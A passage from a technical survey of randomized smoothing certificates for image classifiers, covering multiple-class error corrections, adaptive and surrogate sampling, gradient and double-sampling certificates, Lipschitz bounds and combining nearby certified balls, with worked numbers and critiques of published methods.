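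The usual safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of limits that have to hold at once. With a limit for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each limit may fail with a probability of one in a million. At n = 10,000, this lowers the maximum certified radius for a unanimous input from 3.20σ to 2.99σ. The separate limits don't help such an input, because the other classes have no votes. But they raise the radius of the input with shares of 45% and 20% from zero to about 0.29σ.

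Delattre and colleagues make the correction smaller by merging classes. Their class partitioning method uses the first small sample to form three groups, which are the leading class, the second class, and all other classes. As long as the third group has more votes than the second class, the method moves the largest class in it to a separate group. The second sample then gives a lower limit for the leading class and an upper limit for each other group. No class can be more probable than the group that contains it, so the largest of these upper limits also bounds p_B. The method typically ends with three to five groups, and it divides α by that number instead of by 1,000. With five groups, the ceiling in the example above is 3.14σ, and the input with scattered votes gets about 0.31σ.

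Delattre and colleagues compared the three approaches on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 10,000 copies per image. Correcting for every class certified more images than the simple formula at high noise levels, where votes spread across classes, but the simple formula did better at low noise levels. Class partitioning stayed close to the better of the two at both high and low noise levels and beat both in some intermediate cases, without extra passes through the network.

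They also criticize Voráček and Hein (2023) and Voráček (2024) for dividing the error rate α incorrectly, apparently by assigning α/2 each to the winner and the runner-up, whatever the number of classes. They give a counterexample in which intervals without the full correction miss the true probabilities more often than α allows.

Halving α is valid for any number of classes if a separate first sample fixes the winning class and the certificate uses the largest upper limit among all the rivals. That limit is at least as high as the true runner-up's upper limit, so the certificate can be too large only if the winner's lower limit is too high or the true runner-up's upper limit is too low. Each of these has probability at most α/2, so the total is at most α. Errors in the other 998 intervals do not matter, whereas the objection assumes that all the intervals must be correct at once. Halving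 α also reduces the radius slightly less than class partitioning does, with a ceiling of 3.17σ at n = 10,000. The objection would still apply to a procedure that picks the winner and bounds its probability from the same votes.

### Fewer copies for the same certificate

Using 100,000 copies for every input is wasteful because many inputs need far fewer. If p_A = 0.9 and the user only wants to know whether the radius exceeds 0.5σ, the lower limit on p_A has to exceed 0.69, and 100 copies will almost always establish that. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at the speed Cohen and colleagues reported would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics card.

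Chen and colleagues choose the number of copies separately for each input. The user sets a maximum number, such as 100,000, and the largest acceptable loss of radius compared with using that maximum, such as 0.05. A pilot sample of 1% of the maximum gives a rough interval for p_A. A table computed in advance lists the smallest number of copies that keeps the loss within the limit for each value of p_A. The procedure looks up both ends of the interval and uses the larger number. Inputs with p_A near 1 receive the most copies because extra copies lengthen their radii the most. Inputs with p_A clearly below one half receive no copies beyond the pilot sample.

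On ImageNet with σ = 1, varying the number of copies per image cut the time for 500 images from 962 minutes to 250, with an average of 26,000 copies per image. The average certified radius was 0.958, compared with 0.917 when every image received 26,000 copies. The gain came from easy images, as expected from the ceiling on the certified radius. With 26,000 copies the ceiling is 3.46, so no image could be certified at radius 3.5 under the uniform budget, while certified accuracy there was 13.4% under the variable budget. At radius zero, certified accuracy was slightly lower with the variable budget (40.6% against 41.0%) because hard images received fewer copies.

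The published algorithm has a small statistical flaw. It uses the pilot votes to choose the sample size and then counts them again in the final limit, and it takes the winning class from the same final count. The Clopper–Pearson limit assumes that the class and the number of copies were fixed before the votes were collected, so the stated error rate doesn't strictly follow. Choosing the class from the pilot sample and drawing a fresh sample for the final count would fix this. It would take about 1,000 more copies per image and keep most of the saving.

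Voráček (2024) uses confidence sequences so that the number of copies doesn't have to be fixed in advance. A confidence sequence gives a new limit after every vote, and all of these limits hold simultaneously with probability 1 − α. The user can therefore stop whenever the answer is good enough and still have a valid certificate for that input. Someone who instead recomputes an ordinary Clopper–Pearson limit after every vote and stops at a favourable moment will be wrong with probability greater than α.

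The savings from early stopping depend on the precision required. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that Voráček's method took 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.8 for standard sampling, and 25 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 124, with almost the same certified accuracy. Park and colleagues tested a stopping rule modelled on Voráček's but with a stricter tolerance, and it used an average of 7,281 of 10,000 copies per CIFAR-10 image. Their version of a per-input budget used 5,883.

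### Replacing the noisy copies

Three methods from 2026 try to certify an input with one or a few passes through a network. They save far more computation than adaptive sampling, but they change the guarantee. With CERTIFY, the probability of a wrong certificate is at most 0.1% for every input, because the only randomness is in the noise. A guarantee that holds on average over inputs is weaker, because it allows a method to be wrong every time on some kinds of input if those inputs are rare enough.

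RRISE, the method of Park and colleagues, trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict from a clean image how the votes over its noisy copies would divide. The training targets are vote counts from 10,000 noisy copies of each training image. Because the surrogate can overestimate p_A, a calibration step computes a safety margin δ. For each image in a held-out set, this step subtracts the Clopper–Pearson limit for the surrogate's chosen class from the surrogate's estimate, then sets δ to a high quantile of these differences. If the surrogate's estimate for a new image is q, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(q − δ).

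RRISE replaces 10,000 noisy passes with a single pass. On four image data sets, the share of images it classified correctly with a positive radius was within 0.84 percentage points of the share for full sampling (70.3% against 70.9% on CIFAR-10). The preparation takes a lot of computation, so RRISE uses less in total only after 50,000 to 100,000 images, or about 200,000 when compared with adaptive sampling.

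RRISE's guarantee holds only on average over inputs drawn from the same distribution as the calibration images. The main experiments allowed a 25% error rate for both RRISE and the sampling methods it was compared with, whereas Cohen and colleagues used 0.1%. Park and colleagues report results for lower error rates, down to 1%, separately. A lower error rate requires a larger margin δ, and because the margin is the same for every image, it caps every radius at σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ). A margin of 0.01 would set this cap at 2.33σ, well below the 3.20σ that 10,000 unanimous copies can certify. RRISE therefore saves time but can increase the loss of radius on the inputs where sampling loses most.

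Park and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may fail if the inputs in use differ from the calibration images. Because the surrogate is an ordinary network that receives the input without noise, an attacker can search for images on which it overestimates p_A. The calibration does not cover images chosen this way.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) introduces ProxC, which does allow for attacked inputs. The user fixes a radius r instead of having ProxC compute one, and ProxC approves an input if the network's score for its top class on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer runs the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images. Only images that the certificate fails to certify can count as false approvals, and the threshold must be high enough that ProxC rarely approves them. This guarantees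 that, over many future inputs, at most 5% will be approved even though an attacker has changed their class.

To cover perturbed inputs, ProxC applies the smoothing argument to its own error rate. A perturbation of length r can raise the probability of a false approval, but by no more than the half-space formula allows. The rate on unperturbed images therefore has to stay below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ).

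With σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% for r = 0.14, 0.4% for r = 0.5 and 0.08% for r = 0.75. The basic version cannot approve any images at r = 0.75, because 500 calibration images cannot establish a rate below about 0.2%. A version that classifies thousands of noisy copies of each calibration image can. With 20,000 copies, it approved 39% of ImageNet images at this radius, compared with 60% for the full certificate on the same vision transformer.

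At r = 0.14 on ImageNet, the basic version had a certified accuracy of 48.5%, compared with 56.1% for ordinary smoothing with 2,000 copies. At r = 0.5 the figures were 28.0% and 47.6%. Approval takes one pass and finding the smoothed classifier's answer takes 50, so the total falls from 2,000 passes to 51. ProxC can also serve as a filter, with the full certificate run only on inputs it rejects. At r = 0.14 this combination approved 72% of images, slightly more than the full certificate alone, and needed 829 passes on average. In both uses the guarantee holds only on average, and Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that the error rate can exceed 5% for particular classes.

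Laplace-bridged smoothing, the method of Lin and colleagues, replaces the network's response to noise with a formula. It treats most of the network as linear around the input, which turns Gaussian noise in the image into approximately Gaussian noise in the class scores. It then approximates the class probabilities by a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of proportions that sum to 1. The method draws 100,000 samples from this distribution, which takes little compute, and applies the Clopper–Pearson limit to them as if they were votes. Certification took 0.7 seconds instead of 9.8 on CIFAR-10 and 11 seconds instead of 124 on ImageNet. With a compact network on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, it took 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

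Lin and colleagues present the result as a formal certificate for each input, but the Clopper–Pearson limit accounts only for the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, not for the difference between that distribution and the real network's votes. They prove that the Dirichlet step is accurate when the noise in the class scores is small, but their error bound contains an unspecified constant and leaves out the error from treating the network as linear. They also don't include this bound when computing the radius.

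Their own measurements suggest that this error is very large. On CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.5 and networks of the same type trained without noise, Laplace-bridged smoothing had a reported certified accuracy of 81.1% at radius 0.5, while direct sampling gave 0.8%. Even at radius zero, the figures were 85.4% and 8.4%. If the Laplace-bridged figures described the real smoothed classifier, most noisy copies of most images would receive the correct label, and direct sampling would have given much higher accuracy. The likely cause is the linear approximation, which holds only for small changes to the input. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of about 28, more than 50 times the radius being certified.

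## Measuring more about the classifier than one probability

The ordinary certificate has to hold for every base classifier with the measured p_A. Any further measurement rules out some of these classifiers, and the worst one left can't be worse than before, so the certified radius can't shrink. The noise, the smoothed classifier and its optimal radius R* do not change, so every increase in the certified radius reduces the information loss.

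This holds for exact measurements. With finitely many noisy copies, each new quantity needs its own confidence limit, which uses part of the permitted error probability and often some of the copies. An extra measurement can therefore increase the sampling loss by more than it reduces the information loss.

Finding the worst remaining classifier takes an extension of the Neyman–Pearson lemma that Chernoff and Scheffé published in 1952. Suppose that each measurement is the integral of a known function qᵢ over the region where the base classifier returns class A. For p_A, this function is the density of the noise around x. Let q′ be the density of the noise around the perturbed input x + δ. Among all regions that match the measurements, the one that holds the least of the perturbed noise is

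{ z : q′(z) ≤ k₁q₁(z) + … + kₙqₙ(z) },

with the weights kᵢ set so that the region reproduces the measured values. The proof is short. The difference between q′ and the weighted sum is zero or negative everywhere inside this region and positive everywhere outside, so no other region gives that difference a smaller integral. The weighted sum has the same integral over every region that matches the measurements, so no matching region gives q′ a smaller integral either. With one measurement, this is the likelihood-ratio rule from the ordinary proof.

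### The gradient of the vote share

Class A's share of the votes is a smooth function of the input. Its gradient at x points in the direction in which the share rises fastest, and the length of the gradient is the rate of that rise. If the dissenting votes lie mostly on one side of x, the gradient is long. If they balance, it is zero. In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020), the gradient is the second measurement. For Gaussian noise ε it equals

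∇p_A = E[ ε · 1{f(x + ε) = A} ] / σ²,

where the indicator is 1 when the noisy copy gets a vote for A and 0 otherwise. One can therefore estimate it from votes alone, even though the base classifier's output jumps at the boundary and has no useful gradient of its own.

The most harmful perturbation points against the gradient. Along that direction the likelihood ratio is an exponential function of position, as in the ordinary proof, while the two measurements contribute a constant and a linear term. Class A's worst region is therefore the set of positions where an exponential curve lies below a straight line. The curve crosses the line at most twice, so the region is a slab between two planes. Let w₁ be the position of the plane in front of x, in the direction of the attack, and w₂ the position of the plane behind it, both in units of σ. Two equations fix them:

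Φ(w₁) − Φ(w₂) = p_A

φ(w₁) − φ(w₂) = σ‖∇p_A‖,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The certified radius is σr, where r solves

Φ(w₁ − r) − Φ(w₂ − r) = 1/2.

(Mohapatra and colleagues state the second equation with the opposite sign, which would put the nearer plane on the wrong side of the input. Their derivation supports the version given here.)

For all three shapes, σ = 1 and p_A = 0.9545. The half-space has a gradient of length 0.096, the largest possible for this p_A, so the plane behind the input moves to infinity and the certificate stays at 1.69, which was already optimal. The slab has zero gradient, so the equations put the planes at its actual boundaries, 2 and −2, and the certificate rises from 1.69 to the optimal radius of 2.00. The ball in 3,072 dimensions also has zero gradient, so it gets the same certificate of 2.00, although its optimal radius is 11.5.

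The certified radius is largest when the gradient is zero, so this case shows the most that knowing the gradient can add to the radius. The table gives radii in multiples of σ, assuming the values are known exactly.

| p_A | Radius from p_A alone | Radius with zero gradient | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.58 | 0.25 |
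| 0.999 | 3.09 | 3.29 | 0.20 |

The gain never exceeds about 0.46σ. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, derived the same certificate independently and proved that it is tight. For every possible combination of p_A and gradient length, some base classifier changes its smoothed answer exactly at the certified radius. They call this a fundamental negative result, since no cleverer proof can extract more from the same two numbers. (They call the certificate "second-order" because it amounts to a limit on the curvature of the vote share. Mohapatra and colleagues call it "first-order" because it uses the first derivative.)

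The gain is small because the gradient can be zero even when the dissenting votes lie in only two regions, on opposite sides of the input. A perturbation towards one of these regions meets only half of the dissenting probability, so the certificate is close to what the ordinary formula would give if half as many copies dissented. In a high-dimensional ball, the dissenting votes are spread over thousands of directions, but the gradient can't distinguish the two cases because it is zero in both.

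### What gradient certificates achieved

Estimating the whole gradient vector takes a very large number of noisy copies. Each copy contributes a noise vector whose length grows with the square root of the dimension, while the gradient gets no longer, so the number of copies has to grow in proportion to the dimension. Mohapatra and colleagues put it at about 10 billion for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet image. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported, one graphics card would need about 35 years to process a trillion copies.

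The ℓ2 radius needs only an upper limit on the gradient's length, which takes far fewer noisy copies to estimate. Mohapatra and colleagues split the copies into two halves, estimate the gradient from each half, and take the dot product of the estimates. The errors in the two estimates are independent and tend to cancel, so the number of copies needed grows only with the square root of the dimension. Mohapatra and colleagues used 200,000 copies per CIFAR-10 image and 1.25 million per ImageNet image.

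Even so, the estimate is coarse. Their formula gives an upper limit of about 0.04 on σ‖∇p_A‖ from 200,000 copies of a CIFAR-10 image, even if the true gradient is zero. In the slab example, this lowers the certificate from 2.00 to 1.84, which loses about half of the possible gain before any loss from estimating p_A.

Certified accuracy for ℓ2 perturbations improved only marginally on the networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained. The tightness proof of Levine and colleagues helps explain this, because it limits the gain whatever the true radii are. It is a better explanation than that of Mohapatra and colleagues, who say the existing ℓ2 radii were already near-optimal, because those radii are optimal only for the information used to compute them.

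The improvement was larger for perturbations measured by the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ1 distance) and for those confined to the red channel of the image. This is because knowing the gradient enlarges the certified region most in the direction of the gradient, away from the nearest boundary, and least in the opposite direction. For a linear classifier, the region grows from a ball to the entire half-space on the correct side of the boundary. The ℓ2 radius does not change, however, because it depends on the direction in which the region extends least.

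Levine and colleagues tested the certificate on MNIST digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, where the dimension is only 49, and saw no significant gains with fewer than 10 million copies. Their estimator was less efficient than the one above, with a cost proportional to the dimension. They therefore developed a cheaper alternative, Gaussian dipole smoothing, which classifies noisy copies in opposite pairs, x + ε and x − ε. Let C_S be the probability that both copies in a pair get the winning class, and C_N the probability that the first does and the second does not. The two add up to p_A. After a perturbation of length rσ, the winning class keeps at least

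Φ(Φ⁻¹(C_N) − r) + Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 + C_S)/2) − r) − Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 − C_S)/2) − r)

of the votes. If two opposite copies both dissent, no single perturbation can move the noise towards both of them. In the running example, the formula gives 1.69 for the half-space and 2.00 for the slab and the ball, the same as the gradient does, and the number of copies it needs does not depend on the dimension.

The drawbacks of pairing are that n copies make only n/2 independent pairs and that the procedure has to bound two probabilities. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with σ = 0.25, dipole smoothing gave modest gains, which were clearest with a million copies. Most of the gains were for images with small certified radii. Images with large radii sometimes lost a little, typically less than 1%.

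### All the derivatives together

Higher derivatives would distinguish the ball from the slab. At x, the second derivative of the slab's vote share is −0.22 across the slab. For the ball it is −0.0024 in every direction, about 90 times smaller in magnitude. But for a CIFAR-10 image, the vote share has about 4.7 million distinct second derivatives, and each is harder to estimate than a component of the gradient.

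In principle, measuring every derivative of the vote share at x would eliminate the information loss. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the vote share under Gaussian noise equals its Taylor series, the infinite sum built from all its derivatives at one point, and that this series converges everywhere. The derivatives at x therefore determine the vote share at every other point, and hence the distance to the nearest point where class A's share falls to one half. With two classes, this distance is R*. So theorems that limit what one can certify from p_A alone do not limit certificates in general. The result offers no practical way to compute R*, since measuring even the first derivatives in full takes too much computation.

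### Probing with several noise distributions

Querying the base classifier with different noise also reveals more about it. Ettedgui and colleagues use one fixed distribution to define the smoothed classifier and any number of others only to gather information, whereas the ordinary method uses a single distribution for both. Each additional distribution supplies one more probability for the generalized lemma. Accuracy on unperturbed images stays the same because the system still answers by voting under the original noise.

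With enough noise distributions, the certificate can come as close as desired to the perfect certificate, which is computed with full knowledge of the base classifier. The proof covers smoothing noise that is uniform over a cube. It divides the space around the input into a grid of small cubes and queries the classifier with uniform noise on each. If every noisy copy from a cube gets the winning class, that cube lies inside the winning region. As the grid gets finer, these cubes fill more of the region. This method recovers the base classifier itself, whereas the argument from derivatives recovers only its smoothed version.

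The number of cubes grows exponentially with the dimension. Cutting each axis of the CIFAR-10 input space in half already gives more than 10⁹²⁴ cubes.

Prior knowledge about the boundary greatly reduces this number. If the boundary is known to be a cone with its tip at a given point, only its angle is unknown, and two uniform noises of suitable radii determine it. If the distance to the tip is also unknown, one can first widen the noise until the winning class no longer has every vote. Ettedgui and colleagues suggest that a few concentric noises might similarly map the flat pieces that make up the boundaries of many neural networks, but they do not prove it. Such a certificate is valid only if the boundary has the assumed form, and nobody has shown that an image classifier's boundary is that simple. Widening the noise also requires exact probabilities, since no finite sample can show that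 a class has every vote.

The computation is difficult even with few distributions. It requires finding the weights kᵢ, and each trial value involves integrals in thousands of dimensions over densities that can be too large or small for ordinary computer arithmetic. Ettedgui and colleagues show that Gaussian probing noise reduces these integrals to two dimensions, one along the perturbation and one for the distance from its axis. With n uniform noises, there are at most 2ⁿ candidate regions to check. They leave fitting the weights as an open problem and do not present a working certificate.

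Noise that is centred on x and the same in every direction is the easiest kind to handle, but it measures only how often the base classifier returns the winning class at each distance from x, not how this varies with direction. The proof must therefore assume that all the noisy copies assigned to another class at a given distance lie on the side towards which the perturbation points. This assumption is harmless for the ball, where every copy beyond a certain distance is assigned to another class. For the slab, it moves such copies from both sides to one, which makes the slab very close to a half-space again. The next table gives the certified radius for the three shapes in 3,072 dimensions, with σ = 1, p_A = 0.9545 and all measurements exact.

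| What is known | Half-space | Slab | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_A | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| p_A and the gradient | 1.69 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| The winning share at every distance from x | 1.69 | 1.69 | 11.5 |
| Everything (R*) | 1.69 | 2.00 | 11.5 |

The gradient closes the gap for the slab, and concentric noises close it for the ball. Which measurement is more useful therefore depends on the shape of real networks' decision boundaries. For many CIFAR-10 images, attacks by Cullen and colleagues found boundaries more like one side of a slab than a ball, so concentric noises probably can't improve the certificates for those images much.

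### Double sampling

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a working procedure. It estimates p_A under the smoothing noise P and a second probability, q_A, under an additional noise distribution Q. It then looks for the largest radius at which every base classifier consistent with both estimates still gives the winning class more than half of the votes.

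Li and colleagues prove that, with two classes, one extra distribution Q is enough to certify the optimal radius if Q covers exactly the region where the base classifier returns one of them. In the ball example, Q could be the smoothing noise restricted to copies within 56.6 of x. All of these copies get class A, so q_A = 1. The ball of radius 56.6 holds 95.45% of the smoothing noise, and p_A is also 95.45%, so class A has zero probability outside the ball. Thus p_A and q_A together determine the region completely, and the certificate rises from 1.69 to 11.5. However, choosing this Q requires knowing the region in advance.

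Estimating q_A from a finite sample removes most of the gain. Suppose that 50,000 copies from Q all get class A, and that the permitted error for this estimate is 0.05%. The lower limit on q_A is then 0.99985, which is consistent with a flat boundary at a distance of about 3.6 that cuts off the remaining 0.015%. The certified radius is about 3.5, which is still twice the ordinary certificate but less than a third of the optimal radius.

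In practice, Li and colleagues choose Q to be either a truncated version of the smoothing noise or noise of the same type with a smaller spread. With a truncated Q, the worst-case region is defined by one likelihood-ratio threshold inside the truncation radius and another outside it. Two binary searches can find the weights, because q_A depends only on the inner threshold. The symmetry of the noise reduces every integral to one dimension. An outer binary search then finds the largest radius that can be certified, and the procedure rounds all numerical errors so that they cannot overstate this radius.

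### A radius that grows with the dimension

Li and colleagues also prove that the certified radius can grow with the square root of the input dimension d. They assume a concentration property: the base classifier returns the correct class everywhere within some distance T of the input, where T is large enough for the ball of radius T to hold a fixed share of Gaussian noise, such as half. For sufficiently large d, double sampling then certifies a radius of at least

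0.02σ√d.

This is 1.1σ at CIFAR-10's dimension and 7.8σ at ImageNet's. The ordinary certificate reaches 1.28σ at p_A = 0.9, so the guaranteed minimum is large by comparison only in very high dimension.

The theorem does not apply to ordinary Gaussian smoothing. In high dimensions, almost all Gaussian noise lies in a thin shell, at nearly the same distance from x. A perturbation whose length is a fixed fraction of σ√d pushes nearly all of this shell outside the ball of radius T, and outside that ball the base classifier may return any class. The smoothed classifier's answer can then change, so no proof could certify such a radius. The ball example is consistent with this, since its optimal radius grows only with the fourth root of the dimension.

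Li and colleagues therefore smooth with a generalized Gaussian, whose density is proportional to

‖ε‖^(−2k) exp(−‖ε‖² / 2σ′²),

with k slightly below d/2 and σ′ adjusted to keep the mean squared length of the noise the same. The extra factor spreads the noise over a wide range of distances. In their ImageNet experiments, the standard deviation of the squared length is 50% of its mean, compared with 0.4% for ordinary Gaussian noise. After a long perturbation, much of this noise still lands where the classifier is correct.

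The √d radius depends on both a change of noise and a second measurement. The new noise creates a smoothed classifier with a larger optimal radius, and the second measurement allows a proof to certify more of that radius. Finite sampling weakens the result here too. When Li and colleagues replaced exact probabilities with confidence limits in a simulation, the growth with dimension quickly flattened. The certificates do not rely on the concentration assumption, because they use the measured q_A, whatever its value.

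### Measured gains from double sampling

To isolate the effect of the proof, Li and colleagues compared double sampling with the ordinary certificate on the same networks. Both methods used generalized Gaussian noise and 100,000 copies in total. Double sampling used half the copies to estimate each probability. On ImageNet, it used truncated noise for Q. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the concentration property holds less well, noise with 80% of the original spread worked better for Q. The table gives certified accuracy for networks trained on noisy images, using the best of three noise levels at each radius.

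| Data set | Certificate | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 96.9% | 88.4% | 25.5% |
| MNIST | Double sampling | 97.0% | 89.8% | 34.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 41.3% | 18.9% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Double sampling | 42.7% | 20.6% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 47.0% | 33.2% | 13.7% |
| ImageNet | Double sampling | 48.4% | 35.3% | 18.7% |

These gains come from a better proof, since the networks and the noise are the same. The increase in radius is moderate, about an eighth for radii near 2 on ImageNet. Double sampling certified 14.2% of images there at radius 2.25, slightly more than the ordinary certificate did at 2.0.

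A replication, *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2023), largely confirms the gains on CIFAR-10 at larger radii. With σ = 0.25 and training on noisy images, certified accuracy at radius 0.75 was 17.5%, compared with 17.3% in the original paper and 13.4% for the ordinary certificate. The results at small radii are less clear. For one training method, the replicated accuracy at radius 0.25 was 60.5%, below the 63.9% the original paper reported for the ordinary certificate. The proof can't explain a drop of that size, so the cause is presumably differences between the trained networks, which at small radii outweigh the benefit of double sampling.

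In another ImageNet experiment, Li and colleagues took a network trained with ordinary Gaussian noise and smoothed it with generalized Gaussian noise. Double sampling roughly doubled the certified radii. When the network was also trained with the generalized noise, certified accuracy rose overall, but the second measurement added less. The researchers suspect that existing training methods favour the ordinary certificate because those methods were designed with it in mind.

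Li and colleagues acknowledge that the best systems using ordinary Gaussian noise, strong training and the ordinary certificate match or slightly exceed their results. Double sampling reduces the information loss for its own smoothed classifier, but it did not give users larger radii than those systems already could.

### Smoothness of the base classifier

The measurements so far treat the base classifier as a black box whose answer may change abruptly anywhere. The worst cases depend on such changes, since each has a boundary where the vote jumps from 0 to 1. A limit on how fast the network's output can change would rule out these jumps.

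A certificate can use a limit of this kind only if the smoothed classifier averages the network's scores, which are numbers between 0 and 1, instead of counting votes. Averaging changes the smoothed classifier slightly and gives it its own optimal radius. A fair comparison therefore computes both certificates, one that uses smoothness and one that ignores it, from the same averaged scores.

Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, derive the benefit for the raw averaged score. If a score between 0 and 1 has Lipschitz constant L, the Lipschitz constant of its smoothed version is at most

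L · erf( 1 / (2√2 Lσ) ),

where erf is the error function. The worst case is a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 with slope L over a distance of 1/L. Smoothing averages the slope over the noise, and the slope is zero off the ramp. The result is therefore L times the probability that the noise lands on the ramp, and the error function gives this probability when the ramp is centred on the input.

The bound approaches 1/(σ√(2π)), the limit that smoothing imposes on its own, for a very steep network and L for a very gentle one. Combining the two limits helps most when they are equal, at σ = 1/(L√(2π)). The bound is then 21% below either limit, which makes the certified radius about 26% larger.

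Delattre and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a network whose architecture guarantees a Lipschitz constant L of at most 5, so the resulting certificates are valid. At radius 0.25, certified accuracy was 27.2% for the network without smoothing, 28.2% for the smoothed network with the bound that does not use L, and 39.1% with the combined bound. At radius 0.5, the figures were 9.2%, 0% and 13.5%, in the same order.

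The comparison leaves out the ordinary formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is never weaker than the raw bound that ignores L. At an averaged score of 0.9, the raw bound gives a radius of 1.00σ, and the combined bound gives 1.27σ at the noise level where L helps most. The ordinary formula gives 1.28σ without any knowledge of the network. At higher scores and the same noise level, the ordinary formula gives clearly larger radii, since the combined bound can't exceed about 1.6σ. But if L is half as large and σ is unchanged, the combined bound gives about 2.0σ at a score of 0.9.

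In their 2025 paper, Delattre and colleagues combine the ordinary formula with knowledge of L by applying Φ⁻¹ to the averaged score before bounding its slope. Without smoothness, the transformed score has Lipschitz constant 1/σ. With it, the slope at a point where the averaged score is p is at most

L · [Φ_σ(s₀ + 1/L) − Φ_σ(s₀)] / φ(Φ⁻¹(p)),

where Φ_σ is the cumulative distribution function of the noise along one direction. The ramp now runs from s₀ to s₀ + 1/L, and s₀ takes the value that makes the averaged score equal to p. As L grows, the ramp turns into a step and the bound returns to 1/σ.

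The gain is easy to calculate because averaging a ramp over Gaussian noise is the same as averaging a step over Gaussian noise plus independent uniform noise of width 1/L. Knowing L therefore increases the radius as much as adding some noise would, but without reducing accuracy. With σ = 0.12, L = 4 and an averaged score of 0.9, the radius rises from 0.154 to 0.180, or 17%. If the ramp is much narrower than the Gaussian noise, the uniform noise has little effect, so knowing L barely increases the radius.

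### Why estimated constants do not give certificates

For ordinary networks, nobody knows a useful value of L. The simplest upper bound is the product of all the layers' Lipschitz constants, which is enormous because it is calculated as if every layer amplified the same change as strongly as it can. For ResNet-110, a standard image classifier, trained with σ = 0.5, Delattre and colleagues obtained a product of 9.7 billion, while a search for the steepest change near the input found only 19. For LiResNet, a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, the two values were 6 and 4.8.

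A certificate can't use the value of 19, because the proof needs an upper bound on the maximum slope and 19 is only a lower bound. It is the steepest slope found by a search that follows the gradient uphill, much like an adversarial attack. Delattre and colleagues therefore present radii computed from such estimates only as approximations.

The search also covers too small a region, because the theorem requires the slope limit to hold wherever noisy copies land. Noise with σ = 0.12 typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 6.6, but the search stays within 0.15 of the input. Even the exact maximum slope within that distance would not be enough.

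Even a proven value of 19 would add little for ResNet-110. The ramp would be about 0.05 wide, and the certified radius would grow by less than 0.1% at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% at σ = 0.12. Neglected smoothness therefore probably explains little of the gap for standard networks. The gain would be larger for LiResNet at σ = 0.12. At an averaged score of 0.9, the valid product of 6 would lengthen the radius by about 8%, and the estimate of 4.8 would lengthen it by about 12% if someone could prove it.

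## Combining the certificates of nearby points

A certificate can also draw on measurements at other inputs. *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that a certified ball around one point guarantees the class of every other point inside it. If a neighbour's ball contains the input, it also guarantees the class within some distance of the input, without any change to the smoothed classifier. But with exact probabilities, a single neighbouring ball can never certify a larger radius than the input's own ball does, and most of the reported gain probably comes from sampling error.

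### One helper ball

Let the input x have certified radius r₁, and let a helper point x₂ at distance d have certified radius r₂, larger than d. Any point within r₂ − d of x lies within r₂ of the helper, by the triangle inequality. The helper's ball therefore certifies the radius

r′ = r₂ − d

around x. This beats the input's own certificate if r₂ is greater than r₁ + d. For example, if r₁ = 0.50 and a helper 0.10 away has a radius of 0.65, then r′ = 0.55.

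No base classifier can produce these numbers if the probabilities are exact. The Lipschitz bound of Salman and colleagues implies that the certified radius can grow by at most d over a distance d, so in the example the helper's true certified radius is at most 0.60, and r′ is at most 0.50. The same limit applies to the formula with two probabilities, because it applies to both the winner's term and the runner-up's term.

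A helper comes closest to being useful when the boundary is flat. If x₂ lies straight behind x, a distance d further from the boundary, its certified radius is exactly r₁ + d. Its ball then touches the boundary at the same point as the ball around x, and r′ = r₁. A helper in any other direction gives a smaller r′. No helper could improve on r₁ here, because r₁ is already the optimal radius. When the boundary is curved, the optimal radius is larger than r₁, but r₂ still cannot exceed r₁ + d, so a single helper cannot improve the certificate.

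### Two helper balls

The surface of the helper's ball is closest to x at the point directly opposite the helper, at distance r₂ − d from x. Cullen and colleagues cover this point with a second ball, centred at a point x₃ on the other side of x from the helper. The nearest unprotected points then lie on the ring where the two surfaces meet.

Let d₂ and d₃ be the distances of the two helpers from x. Take a point on the ring at distance R from x, and let t be its position along the line through the three centres, measured from x towards x₂. Its distances from the two helpers give

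R² − 2td₂ + d₂² = r₂²

R² + 2td₃ + d₃² = r₃².

Multiplying the first equation by d₃ and the second by d₂, then adding them, removes t:

R² = (d₃r₂² + d₂r₃²)/(d₂ + d₃) − d₂d₃.

Suppose again that r₁ = 0.50, and that two helpers on opposite sides of x, each 0.10 away, have radii of 0.58 and 0.52. Individually, they certify radii of 0.48 and 0.42 around x. Together they give R² = (0.3364 + 0.2704)/2 − 0.01 = 0.2934, so R = 0.54.

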